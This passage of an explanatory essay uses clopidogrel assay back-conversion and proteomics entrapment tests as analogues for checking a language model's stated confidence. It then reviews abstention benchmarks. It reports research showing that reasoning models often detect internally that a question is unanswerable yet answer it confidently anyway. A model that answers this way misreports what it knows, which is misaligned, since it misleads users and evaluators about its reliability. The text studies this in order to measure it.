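This last problem, back-conversion, affects clopidogrel, which heart patients take to prevent blood clots. Clopidogrel is an acid with a methyl group attached. The body removes the methyl group from most of the drug, leaving an inactive acid. It then attaches a sugar-like molecule to some of that acid where the methyl group was, producing clopidogrel acyl glucuronide.

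Before measuring the drug, a laboratory must remove the proteins from the plasma, commonly by adding methanol, which makes them clump together. Methanol can also replace the sugar-like part of the acyl glucuronide with a methyl group, turning it into clopidogrel. The instrument can't distinguish this clopidogrel from the drug in the patient's blood because they are the same molecule. The reaction continues for as long as the extract stands before measurement.

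Spiked plasma contains no metabolites, so it can't reveal errors that metabolites cause. In *Development and validation of an HPLC-MS/MS method to determine clopidogrel* (2010), Silvestro, Gheorghe and colleagues describe an assay that had met all the US Food and Drug Administration's criteria on spiked plasma, including those for stability in storage. When they ran samples from their first study in people, the clopidogrel readings more than doubled in extracts waiting at 10 °C. They suspected a metabolite, but tests with the known metabolites did not reproduce the problem. In *Development and validation of an HPLC–MS/MS method to quantify clopidogrel acyl glucuronide* (2011), Silvestro, Gheorghe and colleagues confirmed that the newly described acyl glucuronide was a major source of the increase.

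The chemists had roughly the right idea about what was wrong, and they planted the substances they suspected, but the main cause wasn't among them. An evaluator of language models can likewise plant only difficulties that somebody has thought of.

(Two FDA assessors, Falade and Dandamudi, in *Bioanalytical Method Validation of ANDAs*, name the plain acid as the source instead. The acid was already well known in 2010, so the failed tests presumably included it, which counts against their account.)

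Very little of the metabolite has to convert back to clopidogrel to inflate the measured concentration. In the 2011 study, the acyl glucuronide metabolite averaged 470 ng/mL, while clopidogrel reached an average peak of 1.35 ng/mL. If 1% of the metabolite converted back, it would add about 3.1 ng/mL of clopidogrel after adjusting for molecular weight, which is more than twice the drug's true peak.

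An error like this could make two different tablets look alike. Suppose the original tablet gives a peak of 1.35 ng/mL and the generic gives 1.00, which is 26% less. If back-conversion adds 3.1 ng/mL to both, the laboratory reports 4.45 and 4.10, and the gap shrinks to 8%. In practice the added amounts would not be exactly equal, but Falade and Dandamudi warn that even minimal back-conversion would bias such a comparison.

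### The 2006 workshop

The FDA and the American Association of Pharmaceutical Scientists (AAPS) held workshops on drug assays in 1990 and 2000, which led to the FDA's 2001 guidance. They held another on 1–3 May 2006 in Arlington, Virginia. *Quantitative Bioanalytical Methods Validation and Implementation*, the workshop report by Viswanathan, Bansal and colleagues (2007), acknowledges that spiked controls may not adequately mimic samples from dosed subjects (incurred samples), for reasons such as back-conversion and differences in protein binding.

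The conclusions in Viswanathan (2007), another published version of the report, describe "a major concern" about whether results on incurred samples were stable and reproducible. Laboratories were to address this concern for every method, but the workshop left the approach to their scientific judgment.

The concern seems to have come from FDA inspections. Someone who attended the workshop wrote in an online forum thread, *Incurred Sample Re-analysis*, that it arose from findings at bioequivalence trials (studies that compare two versions of a drug), at least those run by MDS in Canada. By this account, the FDA said it did not yet have enough data to prescribe a procedure. Another post in the thread mentions differences between first and repeat results far larger than 20–30%, and cites a December 2004 FDA letter to MDS. These are forum recollections, and the letter was mostly about contamination.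 This evidence supports the view that results were failing to repeat, but not that metabolites were to blame.

Falade and Dandamudi describe a case from the FDA's reviews of generic drugs that shows how large such discrepancies can be. A laboratory re-measured 195 samples because their first results were above the assay's upper limit of about 500 ng/mL. For 70% of them, the second result was well below that limit. One sample fell from 812.6 to 171.1 ng/mL and another from 796.2 to 228.6. Nobody found the cause, and the company repeated the study.

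Agreeing on a procedure took a few more years. *Building ISR Confidence* (Drug Discovery and Development, 2009) reports that a follow-up workshop settled on re-measuring 5–10% of samples and requiring two-thirds of the repeats to agree within set limits. M10 now has a similar rule.

### The rule in M10

Under M10, a laboratory re-measures 10% of the first 1,000 samples in a study and 5% of the rest. A study with 2,400 samples therefore needs at least 100 + 70 = 170 repeats. The laboratory uses the same method but in a separate run on a different day. It picks some samples from near the drug's peak in the blood and some from when the body is clearing it. It must not pool the samples, since averaging could hide an odd result.

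ICH asks for this check in several kinds of study, including all pivotal bioequivalence studies and the first trial in people. It also asks for a new check when the drug is given to a different kind of patient, such as people with impaired kidneys. The pregnancy serum in the vitamin D studies shows why repeating the check is sensible.

For each repeat, the laboratory calculates the difference as a percentage of the mean of the two results:

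$$d = \frac{\text{repeat} - \text{first}}{(\text{repeat} + \text{first})/2} \times 100\%$$

At least two-thirds of the repeats must lie within ±20% for chromatographic methods, or within ±30% for ligand-binding assays (such as those for vitamin D).

The table applies the 20% limit to an invented set of results and to clopidogrel results from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2016), *Development and validation of an HPLC–MS/MS method to determine clopidogrel*. They discovered back-conversion in their own assay by reanalysing incurred samples. They measured four extracts from dosed volunteers, left them at room temperature for 16 hours and measured them again.

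| Sample | First result | Repeat | Difference | Within ±20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 1 (ng/mL) | 100 | 112 | +11.3% | Yes |
| Invented 2 | 250 | 210 | −17.4% | Yes |
| Invented 3 | 40 | 50 | +22.2% | No |
| Invented 4 | 800 | 790 | −1.3% | Yes |
| Invented 5 | 500 | 610 | +19.8% | Yes |
| Invented 6 | 60 | 90 | +40.0% | No |
| Clopidogrel 1 (pg/mL) | 331.5 | 2,267 | +149.0% | No |
| Clopidogrel 2 | 253.2 | 2,954 | +168.4% | No |
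| Clopidogrel 3 | 634.9 | 1,725 | +92.4% | No |
| Clopidogrel 4 | 3,018 | 7,143 | +81.2% | No |

The invented set passes because four of six is exactly two-thirds, even though one repeat is 50% higher than the first result. The clopidogrel set fails with none of four. A formal reanalysis would prepare new extracts from the stored plasma, so the clopidogrel rows only illustrate the arithmetic. The spiked controls for the clopidogrel assay had passed at all three concentrations and stayed stable in every condition.

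The rule is fairly lenient. If errors are random and follow a bell curve, a chromatographic method just meets the two-thirds requirement when its individual results have a standard deviation of about 15%. For a ligand-binding assay, the figure is about 22%. Validation customarily limits scatter to 15% and 20% respectively, so the rule roughly tests whether a method repeats as well on real samples as it had to on spiked ones.

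A consistent shift can also pass the check. If a method with only 5% scatter read 15% higher on every repeat, roughly three quarters of the repeats would still be within the limit. ICH therefore advises laboratories to investigate large or systematic differences even after a pass. Its example is a study in which every repeat from one subject fails, possibly because something in that person's plasma interferes with the assay.

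### Failures and their causes

After a failure, the laboratory has to investigate and fix the cause. If it can't find one, it has to report how the failure might affect the study. The repeats never replace the original results. FDA's *M10 Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis Questions and Answers* (2024) recommends that the investigation cover everything from sample handling to analysis and consider whether interference or instability is affecting the method.

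According to Drug Discovery and Development, the European Bioanalysis Forum, an industry group, pointed out in 2009 that a laboratory can fail by carrying out a good method poorly. For example, someone who mixes up two tubes will get repeat results that don't match the originals, whatever the assay.

Falade and Dandamudi cite a survey of generic-drug applications from 2007 to 2014. In 32% of the bioequivalence studies, the laboratory had not taken proper measures to deal with unstable drugs or metabolites. This gives some indication of how common the conditions for failure are, but the share of studies that fail reanalysis could be well above or below 32%, because a study without these precautions might pass and one with them might fail for an unrelated reason.

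Reanalysis also comes late. According to the *AAPS Workshop Report on ICH M10*, workshop participants objected when a draft of the guideline described reanalysis as a necessary component of validation. Laboratories validate an assay before they analyse a study's samples, and reanalysis needs samples from people who have already taken the drug. A laboratory can therefore run all its spiked tests in advance and still learn about a problem like back-conversion only once the study is under way.

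### A wrong result can repeat

Reanalysis detects back-conversion only if the two runs differ in something that affects it. Suppose a sample contains 300 pg/mL of clopidogrel, and its extract stands in methanol for 16 hours in both runs. The readings might be 2,200 and 2,250 pg/mL. They differ by only 2.2%, which is excellent agreement, but both are more than seven times too high. If the extract had stood for one hour in the first run and 16 in the second, the repeat would probably have failed.

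Liu and colleagues faced the same limit when they built a better assay. They stopped using methanol and fed plasma directly into an automated system, so that no extract sat waiting to be analyzed. They also pooled plasma from dosed volunteers to make controls that contained the metabolites. Nobody knew the true concentration in these pools, so they used the new assay's first readings, 224.3 and 1,315 pg/mL, as the reference. After 24 hours at room temperature, the readings had changed by less than 9%. This is good evidence that back-conversion had stopped, because it would have raised the readings over time. However, the comparison could not reveal an error already present in the first readings.

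A spiked sample has a known concentration but lacks the metabolites found in an incurred sample, whose concentration is unknown. Using both can still miss an error that occurs only in incurred samples and is the same every time. A second method that works differently can help. When a laboratory wants to combine results from two methods, ICH requires it to compare them on spiked controls and, if available, at least 30 study samples. A comparison with a methanol-free assay could have exposed the clopidogrel error, but two assays that used methanol might have given the same wrong result.

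An evaluator can run a similar check on a language model by asking it the same question twice. Like the sampling check for faithfulness, this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it works even on an open conjecture. If the model first reports 80% confidence and then 30%, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one report is unreliable. The test is more demanding if the evaluator also changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question, just as reanalysis is more likely to catch back-conversion when the waiting times differ.

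A model that reports 80% confidence every time is consistent, but the 80% may still be wrong. The model would probably remain confident in a popular falsehood however the question was reworded.

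## Known false matches planted among proteins to test a stated error rate

Unlike vitamin D and clopidogrel assays, which report a concentration, software that identifies proteins reports something closer to a model's confidence. It lists thousands of results and states what share of them is probably wrong, usually 1%, which amounts to an average confidence of 99%. Researchers test the stated error rate by planting known false matches among the proteins the software searches and counting how many it reports as real.

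### How the software arrives at 1%

To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them into short pieces called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them up and weighs the fragments, and the fragment weights form a spectrum. A search program compares each spectrum with every peptide from a database of proteins, such as all known human proteins, and keeps the best match. The program finds a best match even if the right peptide isn't in the database, so some matches are bound to be wrong.

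The false discovery proportion is the share of wrong entries in one list. It varies from experiment to experiment, and nobody can observe it directly. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over many such experiments, and the software is supposed to keep this average at or below 1%.

Most programs estimate the rate with decoys, which are fake peptides made by shuffling or reversing each real sequence. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) describes the usual procedure. The program finds the best real match and the best decoy match for each spectrum, and the one with the higher score wins. Every decoy win is an error. If a wrong match is equally likely to be real or decoy, the number of decoy wins above a given score estimates how many of the real wins above it are also wrong. The program then uses the lowest score threshold at which

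$$\frac{D + 1}{T} \le \alpha$$

where $D$ is the number of decoy wins, $T$ the number of real wins and $\alpha$ the stated rate. With 49 decoy wins and 5,000 real ones, the ratio is 50 / 5,000, and the program reports the 5,000 real matches at an FDR of 1%.

He, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy for false discovery rate*, proved that the method controls the rate for peptides with a small correction like the added 1, and that the guarantee fails without it. Controlling the rate for individual spectra is harder, partly because several spectra can come from the same peptide and all be matched incorrectly.

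Many programs re-rank their matches with a classifier trained to tell matches to real peptides from matches to decoys, a step this proof doesn't cover. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) point out that one popular re-ranker, Percolator, can use the decoy labels improperly when several spectra come from one peptide. Decoys then drop in the ranking while wrong matches to real peptides do not, so the stated error rate is too low.

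Understating the error rate can make a program look better. Researchers often compare programs by how many proteins each finds at a stated error rate of 1%, which gives an unfair advantage to a program whose true rate is 5%.

### Hiding sequences that cannot be in the sample

Entrapment checks the stated error rate independently of the program that reports it. The evaluator adds sequences to the database that cannot be in the sample, then runs the program as usual. Some evaluators make these sequences by shuffling the real ones. Others take proteins from another species, often the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* when the sample is human. The program uses labels on its decoys to calculate the rate, but the planted sequences have no such labels, so it treats them as real and makes decoys for them too.

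Let $N_E$ be the number of planted sequences on the program's list, $N_T$ the number of other entries, and $r$ the size of the planted set relative to the real one. Every planted entry is wrong, so the share of wrong entries is at least

$$\text{lower bound} = \frac{N_E}{N_T + N_E}$$

This leaves out wrong matches to real sequences. To include them, suppose that wrong matches land on planted sequences in proportion to their share of the database, $r/(1+r)$. If the list has $F$ wrong entries in total, then $N_E = F \times r/(1+r)$. Solving for $F$ gives $N_E(1 + 1/r)$, and so

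$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E}$$

Suppose the database has as many planted sequences as real ones, and the list has 100 planted entries and 9,900 others. The 100 planted entries are certainly wrong, which is 1% of the list. Wrong matches should involve real sequences just as often, so another 100 errors are probably among the 9,900, and the estimated error rate for the whole list is 2%. The table compares this case with three others.

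| Planted entries | Other entries | $r$ | Lower bound | Combined estimate | Verdict on a stated 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9,960 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | Supported |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | Inconclusive |
| 150 | 9,850 | 1 | 1.5% | 3.0% | Contradicted |
| 100 | 9,900 | 5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | Inconclusive |

A lower bound above 1% is evidence that the stated rate is too low. Only a combined estimate below 1%, not merely a lower bound below 1%, can count in the program's favour. Since one list may exceed the stated rate by chance, Wen and colleagues recommend large datasets or averages over several planted sets, and they tolerate small, rare excesses. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive result counts mildly against the program.

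The combined estimate tends to be too high. Some of the real peptides are in the sample, and reporting one of those is not a false discovery. Planted sequences therefore make up more than $r/(1+r)$ of the places where a false discovery can land. To reduce the excess, Wen and colleagues give each real peptide its own shuffled partner and look at how the two score:

$$\text{paired estimate} = \frac{N_E + a + 2b}{N_T + N_E}$$

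Here $a$ is the number of planted peptides on the list whose real partner scored too low to be included, and $b$ is the number whose real partner is on the list with a lower score. When a real peptide is absent from the sample, it and its shuffled partner should be equally likely to score higher. So for every planted peptide on the list without its absent partner, there should be about one absent real peptide on the list without its planted partner. When an absent real peptide and its planted partner are both on the list, the planted one should score higher half the time, so doubling $b$ gives the number of such pairs. With 100 planted entries, $a = 70$ and $b = 5$, the estimate for a list of 10,000 is 1.8% instead of 2%.

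### Which programs kept to their stated rates

Wen and colleagues first tested the estimates on spectra from a mixture of 18 known proteins, averaging the results across 100 random sets of planted sequences. The paired estimate stayed very close to the stated rate, as expected for a well-understood program.

They then added castor bean peptides to the "real" part of the database, 636 for each peptide from the 18 proteins, and gave every peptide in this enlarged set a shuffled partner. The sample contained no castor bean, so matches to castor bean peptides were errors, and they could count nearly all the errors directly. The combined and paired estimates, which used only the shuffled sequences, were close to this count.

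The programs' performance on complex samples depended largely on how the instrument had collected the data. In data-dependent acquisition (DDA), the instrument selects the most abundant peptides and fragments them individually. In data-independent acquisition (DIA), it fragments all the peptides within a broad weight range together. DIA misses fewer peptides, but each spectrum mixes fragments from many of them.

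On DDA data from a human cell line, the paired estimates for Tide, Sage, MS-GF+ and MSFragger were close to the programs' stated error rates for peptides. A fifth program, MaxQuant, also kept to its stated rate for proteins. The combined estimate, which is looser than the paired one, would have left doubts about Tide and Sage.

The DIA results were much worse. Wen and colleagues ran DIA-NN and Spectronaut on ten datasets and EncyclopeDIA on four, all at a stated error rate of 1%. The table counts their verdicts. (A precursor is a peptide with a particular electric charge.) The last column gives the lower bound and paired estimate for the dataset with the highest paired estimate.

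| Program | Level | Valid | Inconclusive | Invalid | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | Precursors | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.3–4.7% |
| DIA-NN | Proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2.0–3.5% |
| Spectronaut | Precursors | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3.8–7.6% |
| Spectronaut | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.0–5.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA | Peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.7–1.3% |
| EncyclopeDIA | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6.7–9.1% |

Most of the inconclusive precursor results were near misses, with ranges such as 0.7–1.3%. For proteins, 21 of 24 tests contradicted the stated rate, though often only by a little. On one ordinary human dataset, for instance, DIA-NN's range was 1.5–2.2%.

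DIA-NN and Spectronaut did worst on a dataset from single cells. DIA-NN reported 48.3% more precursors there at its own 1% threshold than at the threshold where the paired estimate was 1%. On datasets where the estimate was between 1% and 2%, the excess was at most 6.7%. So these programs' error rates were least reliable on an unusual kind of sample, and someone who had tested them only on bulk samples would have had little warning. (The tests used DIA-NN 1.8.1, Spectronaut 18.7 and EncyclopeDIA 2.12.30, and other versions may behave differently.)

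*Integrated View of Baseline Protein Expression in Human Tissues*, a separate reanalysis of 15 human datasets, also found more false matches than the stated error rate in every dataset. At a stated 1% for proteins, even the raw share of planted *Arabidopsis* hits ranged from 1.1% to 4.3%. Of the 1,367 false protein groups, 1,018 appeared in only one dataset. Counting only proteins found in at least seven datasets brought the estimated error rate below 1%. Agreement between datasets is useful here because most of the errors were haphazard, unlike back-conversion in a clopidogrel assay, which can inflate every run in the same way.

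### Earlier tests that seemed to show success

Developers and users had run entrapment tests on DIA programs for years, and many had reported good results. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 entrapment studies and judged that only three, all on DDA data, had used an estimate that could support a stated error rate.

Six of the 17 used the lower bound. Two of those had planted at least five times as many sequences as real ones, so the lower bound was at most 20% short of the combined estimate and the conclusion was more or less sound. The other four had planted too few for this to hold. One of these, *Benchmarking commonly used software suites and analysis workflows for DIA proteomics* (Lou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), added *Arabidopsis* sequences to a search of mouse and yeast proteins and used the percentage of *Arabidopsis* results as a stand-in for the FDR. For DIA-NN and Spectronaut, that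 percentage was below 1.5% for proteins and 0.32% for precursors, which the paper called "equally adequate FDR control".

The largest planted set was about the same size as the real one. At that size, the combined estimate is twice the raw percentage, or up to 3% for proteins and 0.64% for precursors. The precursor result would still support a stated 1% error rate, but the protein result would not. If the planted set were only a tenth the size of the real one, the combined estimate would be 11 times the raw percentage.

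The same study also used the lower bound correctly. With the smallest planted set, *Arabidopsis* proteins made up 6.9% of the proteins that a fourth program, Skyline, reported on data from one instrument and 9.5% on data from another. Both figures are too high even without correction, and Lou and colleagues noted that Skyline does not control the error rate for proteins.

Eight studies, including the original DIA-NN paper, made a subtler mistake. They removed the planted entries from the list and estimated the error rate among the remaining ones as $(N_E/r)/N_T$. In the example with 100 planted entries and 9,900 others, this gives 100 / 9,900, or 1.01%, which seems to match the stated 1% almost exactly. But the program's 1% applied to all 10,000 entries, of which about 200 (2%) were wrong, and removing the planted entries discards half of those errors. The formula usually underestimates the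 error rate, though in unusual cases it can overestimate it.

Planting many more sequences brings the lower bound and the combined estimate closer together, but it also changes the task, because most of the database is then irrelevant. When Wen and colleagues planted eight times as many sequences as there were real ones, the lower bound on the error rate for DIA-NN's proteins rose to almost 7%. With six times as many, Spectronaut's was above 4%. Both programs do poorly under these conditions, but their error rates in an ordinary search may not be as high.

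Practice has begun to change. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, a public benchmark still in alpha, calculates all three estimates and classifies submitted results as valid, inconclusive or invalid. *ProjDIA*, which presents a new DIA program, reports the raw share of planted entries separately from the combined estimate.

### When wrong matches miss the planted sequences

The lower bound requires only that the planted sequences are absent from the sample, but even this assumption can fail. Wen and colleagues found that a foreign species used for planting may also have contaminated their human cell line data, in which case some of the matches counted as errors would be correct.

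The combined and paired estimates also require that a wrong match be at least as likely to land on a planted sequence as that sequence's share of the database implies. But proteins come in families, and a program may confuse a peptide in the sample with a nearly identical one from another human protein. Shuffled sequences don't resemble anything in the sample this closely, so these errors fall mainly on real sequences and the estimate comes out too low. (In the language of the vitamin D studies, the planted sequences lack commutability.) Sequences from a closely related species would resemble human ones more, but they are also more likely to be identical to them. *Systematic Assessment of Entrapment Approaches in DIA Proteomics FDR Validation*, a poster from Biognosys, which makes Spectronaut, warns that a poorly designed planted set can make a program look either better or worse than it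 is. The company has an interest in the matter, but the point is fair.

Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, found a clear failure in two-step searches. Researchers who study gut bacteria may have a database of nearly ten million proteins, so they run a quick search first, keep the proteins with some evidence (such as at least two peptides), and search again among those. This filter removes planted proteins far more often than real ones because planted proteins are not in the sample and can pass only by chance.

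Suppose the database starts with equal numbers of real and planted proteins, and the filter leaves ten real ones for every planted one. The second search then produces a list of 10,000 matches with 550 errors. If the errors are spread evenly over the remaining proteins, 50 of them match planted ones. An evaluator who still assumes $r = 1$ doubles the 50, estimates an error rate of 1% and passes the program, although the true rate is 5.5%.

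These numbers are invented, but Yi and Fu observed the same pattern in 100 simulated datasets for which they knew every right answer. The ordinary test passed a two-step search whose errors exceeded its stated rate. Their remedy is to tie each planted protein to a real one during filtering, so that the program keeps or discards both. The estimates then agreed closely with the true error rate and revealed the excess errors. These came from filtering the program's own decoys separately, and tying the decoys to their real counterparts as well fixed the search. On two sets of human gut data, the repaired search kept to its stated 1% error rate and found 25.7% and 52.1% more peptides than a one-step search.

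The test may also be circular if a program uses shuffled decoys to calculate its error rate and an evaluator uses shuffled sequences to check it, because both may miss the same errors. Dominik Madej and Henry Lam raised this objection in *On the use of tandem mass spectra acquired from samples* (2024), although they accept some forms of planted database sequences as reasonable. Wen and colleagues concede that the objection has some merit, but reply that the test can still catch a program that misuses its decoy labels, since the planted sequences don't carry those labels. They add that shuffled and *Arabidopsis* sequences gave similar results in their DDA comparisons. Their reply is strongest for the DIA failures, most of which rest on the lower bound. It is weaker for the programs that passed, because testing with *Arabidopsis* sequences also fails to detect confusions between nearly identical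 sequences.

Some checks of the assumption use only the program's own output. The software package diagFDR looks at matches so poor that nearly all must be wrong and tests whether about half are decoys, as they should be if the assumption holds. Its documentation describes this as a check of internal consistency that cannot replace entrapment when the decoys may not be representative.

In *PyViscount*, Madej and Lam (2025) create known false matches by removing sequences from the database instead of adding artificial ones. They search the full database, keep only the spectra with high-scoring matches, and assume those matches are right. They then remove a random part of the database and search the rest for each spectrum's best match. If a spectrum's original match was removed, its new match must be wrong. This relies on the original matches being right, and some may not have been. Madej and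 Lam describe a general trade-off in which more control over the data makes the right answers more certain but the data less like ordinary samples.

Their method and entrapment gave similar results over most of the range they tested, with small differences at stated rates between 0.1% and 2%, which includes the 1% that most people use. A third check, based on a list of peptides synthesised for the purpose, gave very different results. Madej and Lam suspect that some of the synthetic peptides had swapped or missing parts, so even a sample made for the test may not contain exactly the peptides on the list.

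An evaluator could also try entrapment on a language model. Suppose a model is given a large collection of scientific claims, mixed with false ones written for the test. It lists 9,900 of the original claims as true, with 99% confidence on average, and also lists 100 of the planted ones. At least 1% of the full list is therefore wrong. Estimating the errors among the other 9,900 is harder than with peptides, because the evaluator would need to know roughly how many of the original claims are false, and whether the model lists invented falsehoods as often as those that textbooks have repeated for decades, which are probably harder to spot.

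## Questions made unanswerable or stripped of information

Evaluators usually make a question harder for a language model by deleting a fact, adding a false one or making a condition vague. They seldom hide false claims among true ones. Altering questions takes little work, because another language model can do the rewriting. The puzzle about the pencil and the boxes was a simple example. The evaluator knows exactly what changed, but still has to work out how confident the model should be in its answer to the altered question, and it shouldn't always be less confident than before.

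### What each change should do to confidence

| Change | Example | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a needed fact | Two boxes left for the pencil | 50% for either box |
| Make a condition vague | A sum over "some positive integers" | Near zero for any particular number |
| Make a condition impossible | The angle of a clock's hands at 25:15 | Near zero for any angle |
| Assume something false | The first person to walk on the Sun | Near zero for any name |
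| Hide what the question refers to | The year "that building" went up | Low for any year |
| Accept several answers | An animal that lives in the desert | High for any correct animal |
| Add a misleading passage | A text naming the wrong election winner | Lower, unless there is good reason to reject the passage |
| Add wrong options (distractors) | Three wrong names beside the right one | Usually higher, since a blind guess is right 25% of the time |
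| Add only a warning | A note that details may be incomplete | Unchanged |

A confidence figure applies to a particular answer. If a question asks about "that building" without identifying it, a model that answers with a year should have low confidence in it, but a model that replies that the question is unclear should be nearly certain. An evaluator who records only the figure will confuse the two cases.

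Deleting a condition from a problem can still leave enough information to narrow the answer to a few candidates. In a competition problem from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version leaves out "beginning with 1". Since 35 7/17 is 602/17, the count of remaining integers must still be a multiple of 17, and trying the multiples leaves four possibilities: 1 to 69 without 7, 10 to 61 without 40, 18 to 52 without 21, and 27 to 44 without 37. With no reason to prefer one of these, an ideal reporter could answer 7 with 25% confidence, or reply with near certainty that the problem has no single answer.

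One model in the study assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. Another earned full marks for replying "I don't know", but it reasoned that infinitely many sets fit. A model that found all four sets that fit and assigned 25% confidence to one of them would have earned nothing, because the scoring accepted only a refusal. Many tests of this kind also record only whether a model declines to answer, which is at best a yes-or-no measure of its confidence.

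### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, put together a broad test of this sort, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. They sort the questions into six scenarios:

- Nobody has an agreed answer, and further details would not help.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
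- The answer depends on personal views.
- The background lacks a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog whose owner wants to know its dose.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Most of the datasets already existed. The researchers made three more by deleting everything before the final question from problems in well-known mathematics and science benchmarks. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, either a plain "I don't know" or an answer with a serious caveat. This judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

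Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions with facts about the patient missing. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average in two models trained to reason at length than in the ordinary models they came from. It fell even on mathematics, where the training had made the models more accurate. With a longer reasoning budget, one of the models solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset less often.

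The reasoning itself often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. The researchers suspect that training rewards definite answers, and there is some support for this in a series of published checkpoints from one model, where abstention dropped after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. They also found that a prompt describing when to abstain helped quite a lot, without many needless refusals. They doubt that this fixes the underlying reasoning. But it does suggest that part of the failure is about what the models take their job to be, and a confidence report that depends on that is a poor guide to what the model knows. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the levels are out of date.)

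### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The blackboard problem comes from a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems in one of five ways: delete a key fact, make a key fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the rewrites to be truly unanswerable, though they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). So perhaps one in eight unchecked SUM problems can be answered, and a model that answers one of these has not failed to abstain. For their own tests, Shi and colleagues used 246 problems that people had verified.

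They then trained four small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and refusals nearly vanished. One 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family refused only 2% of the SUM test problems afterwards. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and refusing them earned the reward, the same model refused 90%. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although it had trained only on mathematics. The evaluation included no answerable factual questions, so the model may have gained a general sense of its own limits, or it may simply have begun to refuse factual questions of any kind. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%.

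Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, asked whether reasoning models recognize that a SUM problem is unanswerable even when they answer it. Their prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". Five open models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems. The failed replies either invented the missing fact or kept returning to the gap until they ran out of space.

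The researchers interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circling cases, and a fair number of the others, the model could correctly abstain. It could usually also explain what was wrong with the problem. These explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was. A model that is interrupted many times also has many chances to abstain at least once.

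The evidence from inside the models is better. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most ended above 80%. The researchers then used them to decide when to encourage the model to abstain. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. If the probes had been detecting something unrelated to answerability, the interventions should have reduced that accuracy more.

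So these models often have information about the gap but leave it out of their answers. It is less clear whether they "know" about the gap in any stronger sense, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, and by late in the reasoning the model may already have written that something is missing. Either way, when a model reports high confidence in its final answer, that doesn't show it failed to detect the problem.

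### Warnings and missing information

Adding a warning to a question and removing information from it are different experiments. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to medical exam questions, the models' confidence changed little. GPT-5's average fell from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning, and GPT-4o-mini's fell the most, from 90% to 86%.

Steady confidence was the right response to these warnings, so the researchers seem wrong, at least for GPT-5, to treat it as a failure to take in uncertainty. The problem is how confident some models were. Mistral-7B was right about half the time but reported at least 97% confidence on average, with or without a warning.

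In their second experiment, they removed the correct option from each question and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place.

| Model | Mean confidence, original | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
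| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% | 97.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 chose the new option to abstain only half as often as GPT-4o and was among the worst models here on that measure. But its confidence fell further than GPT-4o's, and it made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o and the fewest of any model. The two smallest models became more confident when the only right answer was removed.

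However, the question still included all the patient information needed to determine the diagnosis. Only the list of options lacked the correct answer, so "insufficient information" was strictly speaking false. A model that knew the right diagnosis and couldn't find it listed might reasonably have passed over that option. "None of the above" would have been a fairer choice. The experiment is useful for showing how models behave when every available answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what they would do if the question were missing a symptom or a test result.

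A sound test needs both a warning that changes nothing about the question and a deletion that changes the answer, because a system that misreports its confidence can pass either one alone.

| What confidence responds to | Warning added | Needed fact deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The information available | Steady | Falls |
| Cautious wording | Falls | Steady |
| Any change to the question | Falls | Falls |
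| Nothing | Steady | Steady |

A test needs both warnings and deletions. A model whose confidence never changes would look perfect if the test used only warnings, and a model that becomes cautious whenever a question looks unusual would look perfect if it used only deletions. The organisers of the vitamin D exercise took a similar precaution when they added ethanol to the serum that had no added vitamin.

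### Why the answer is in doubt

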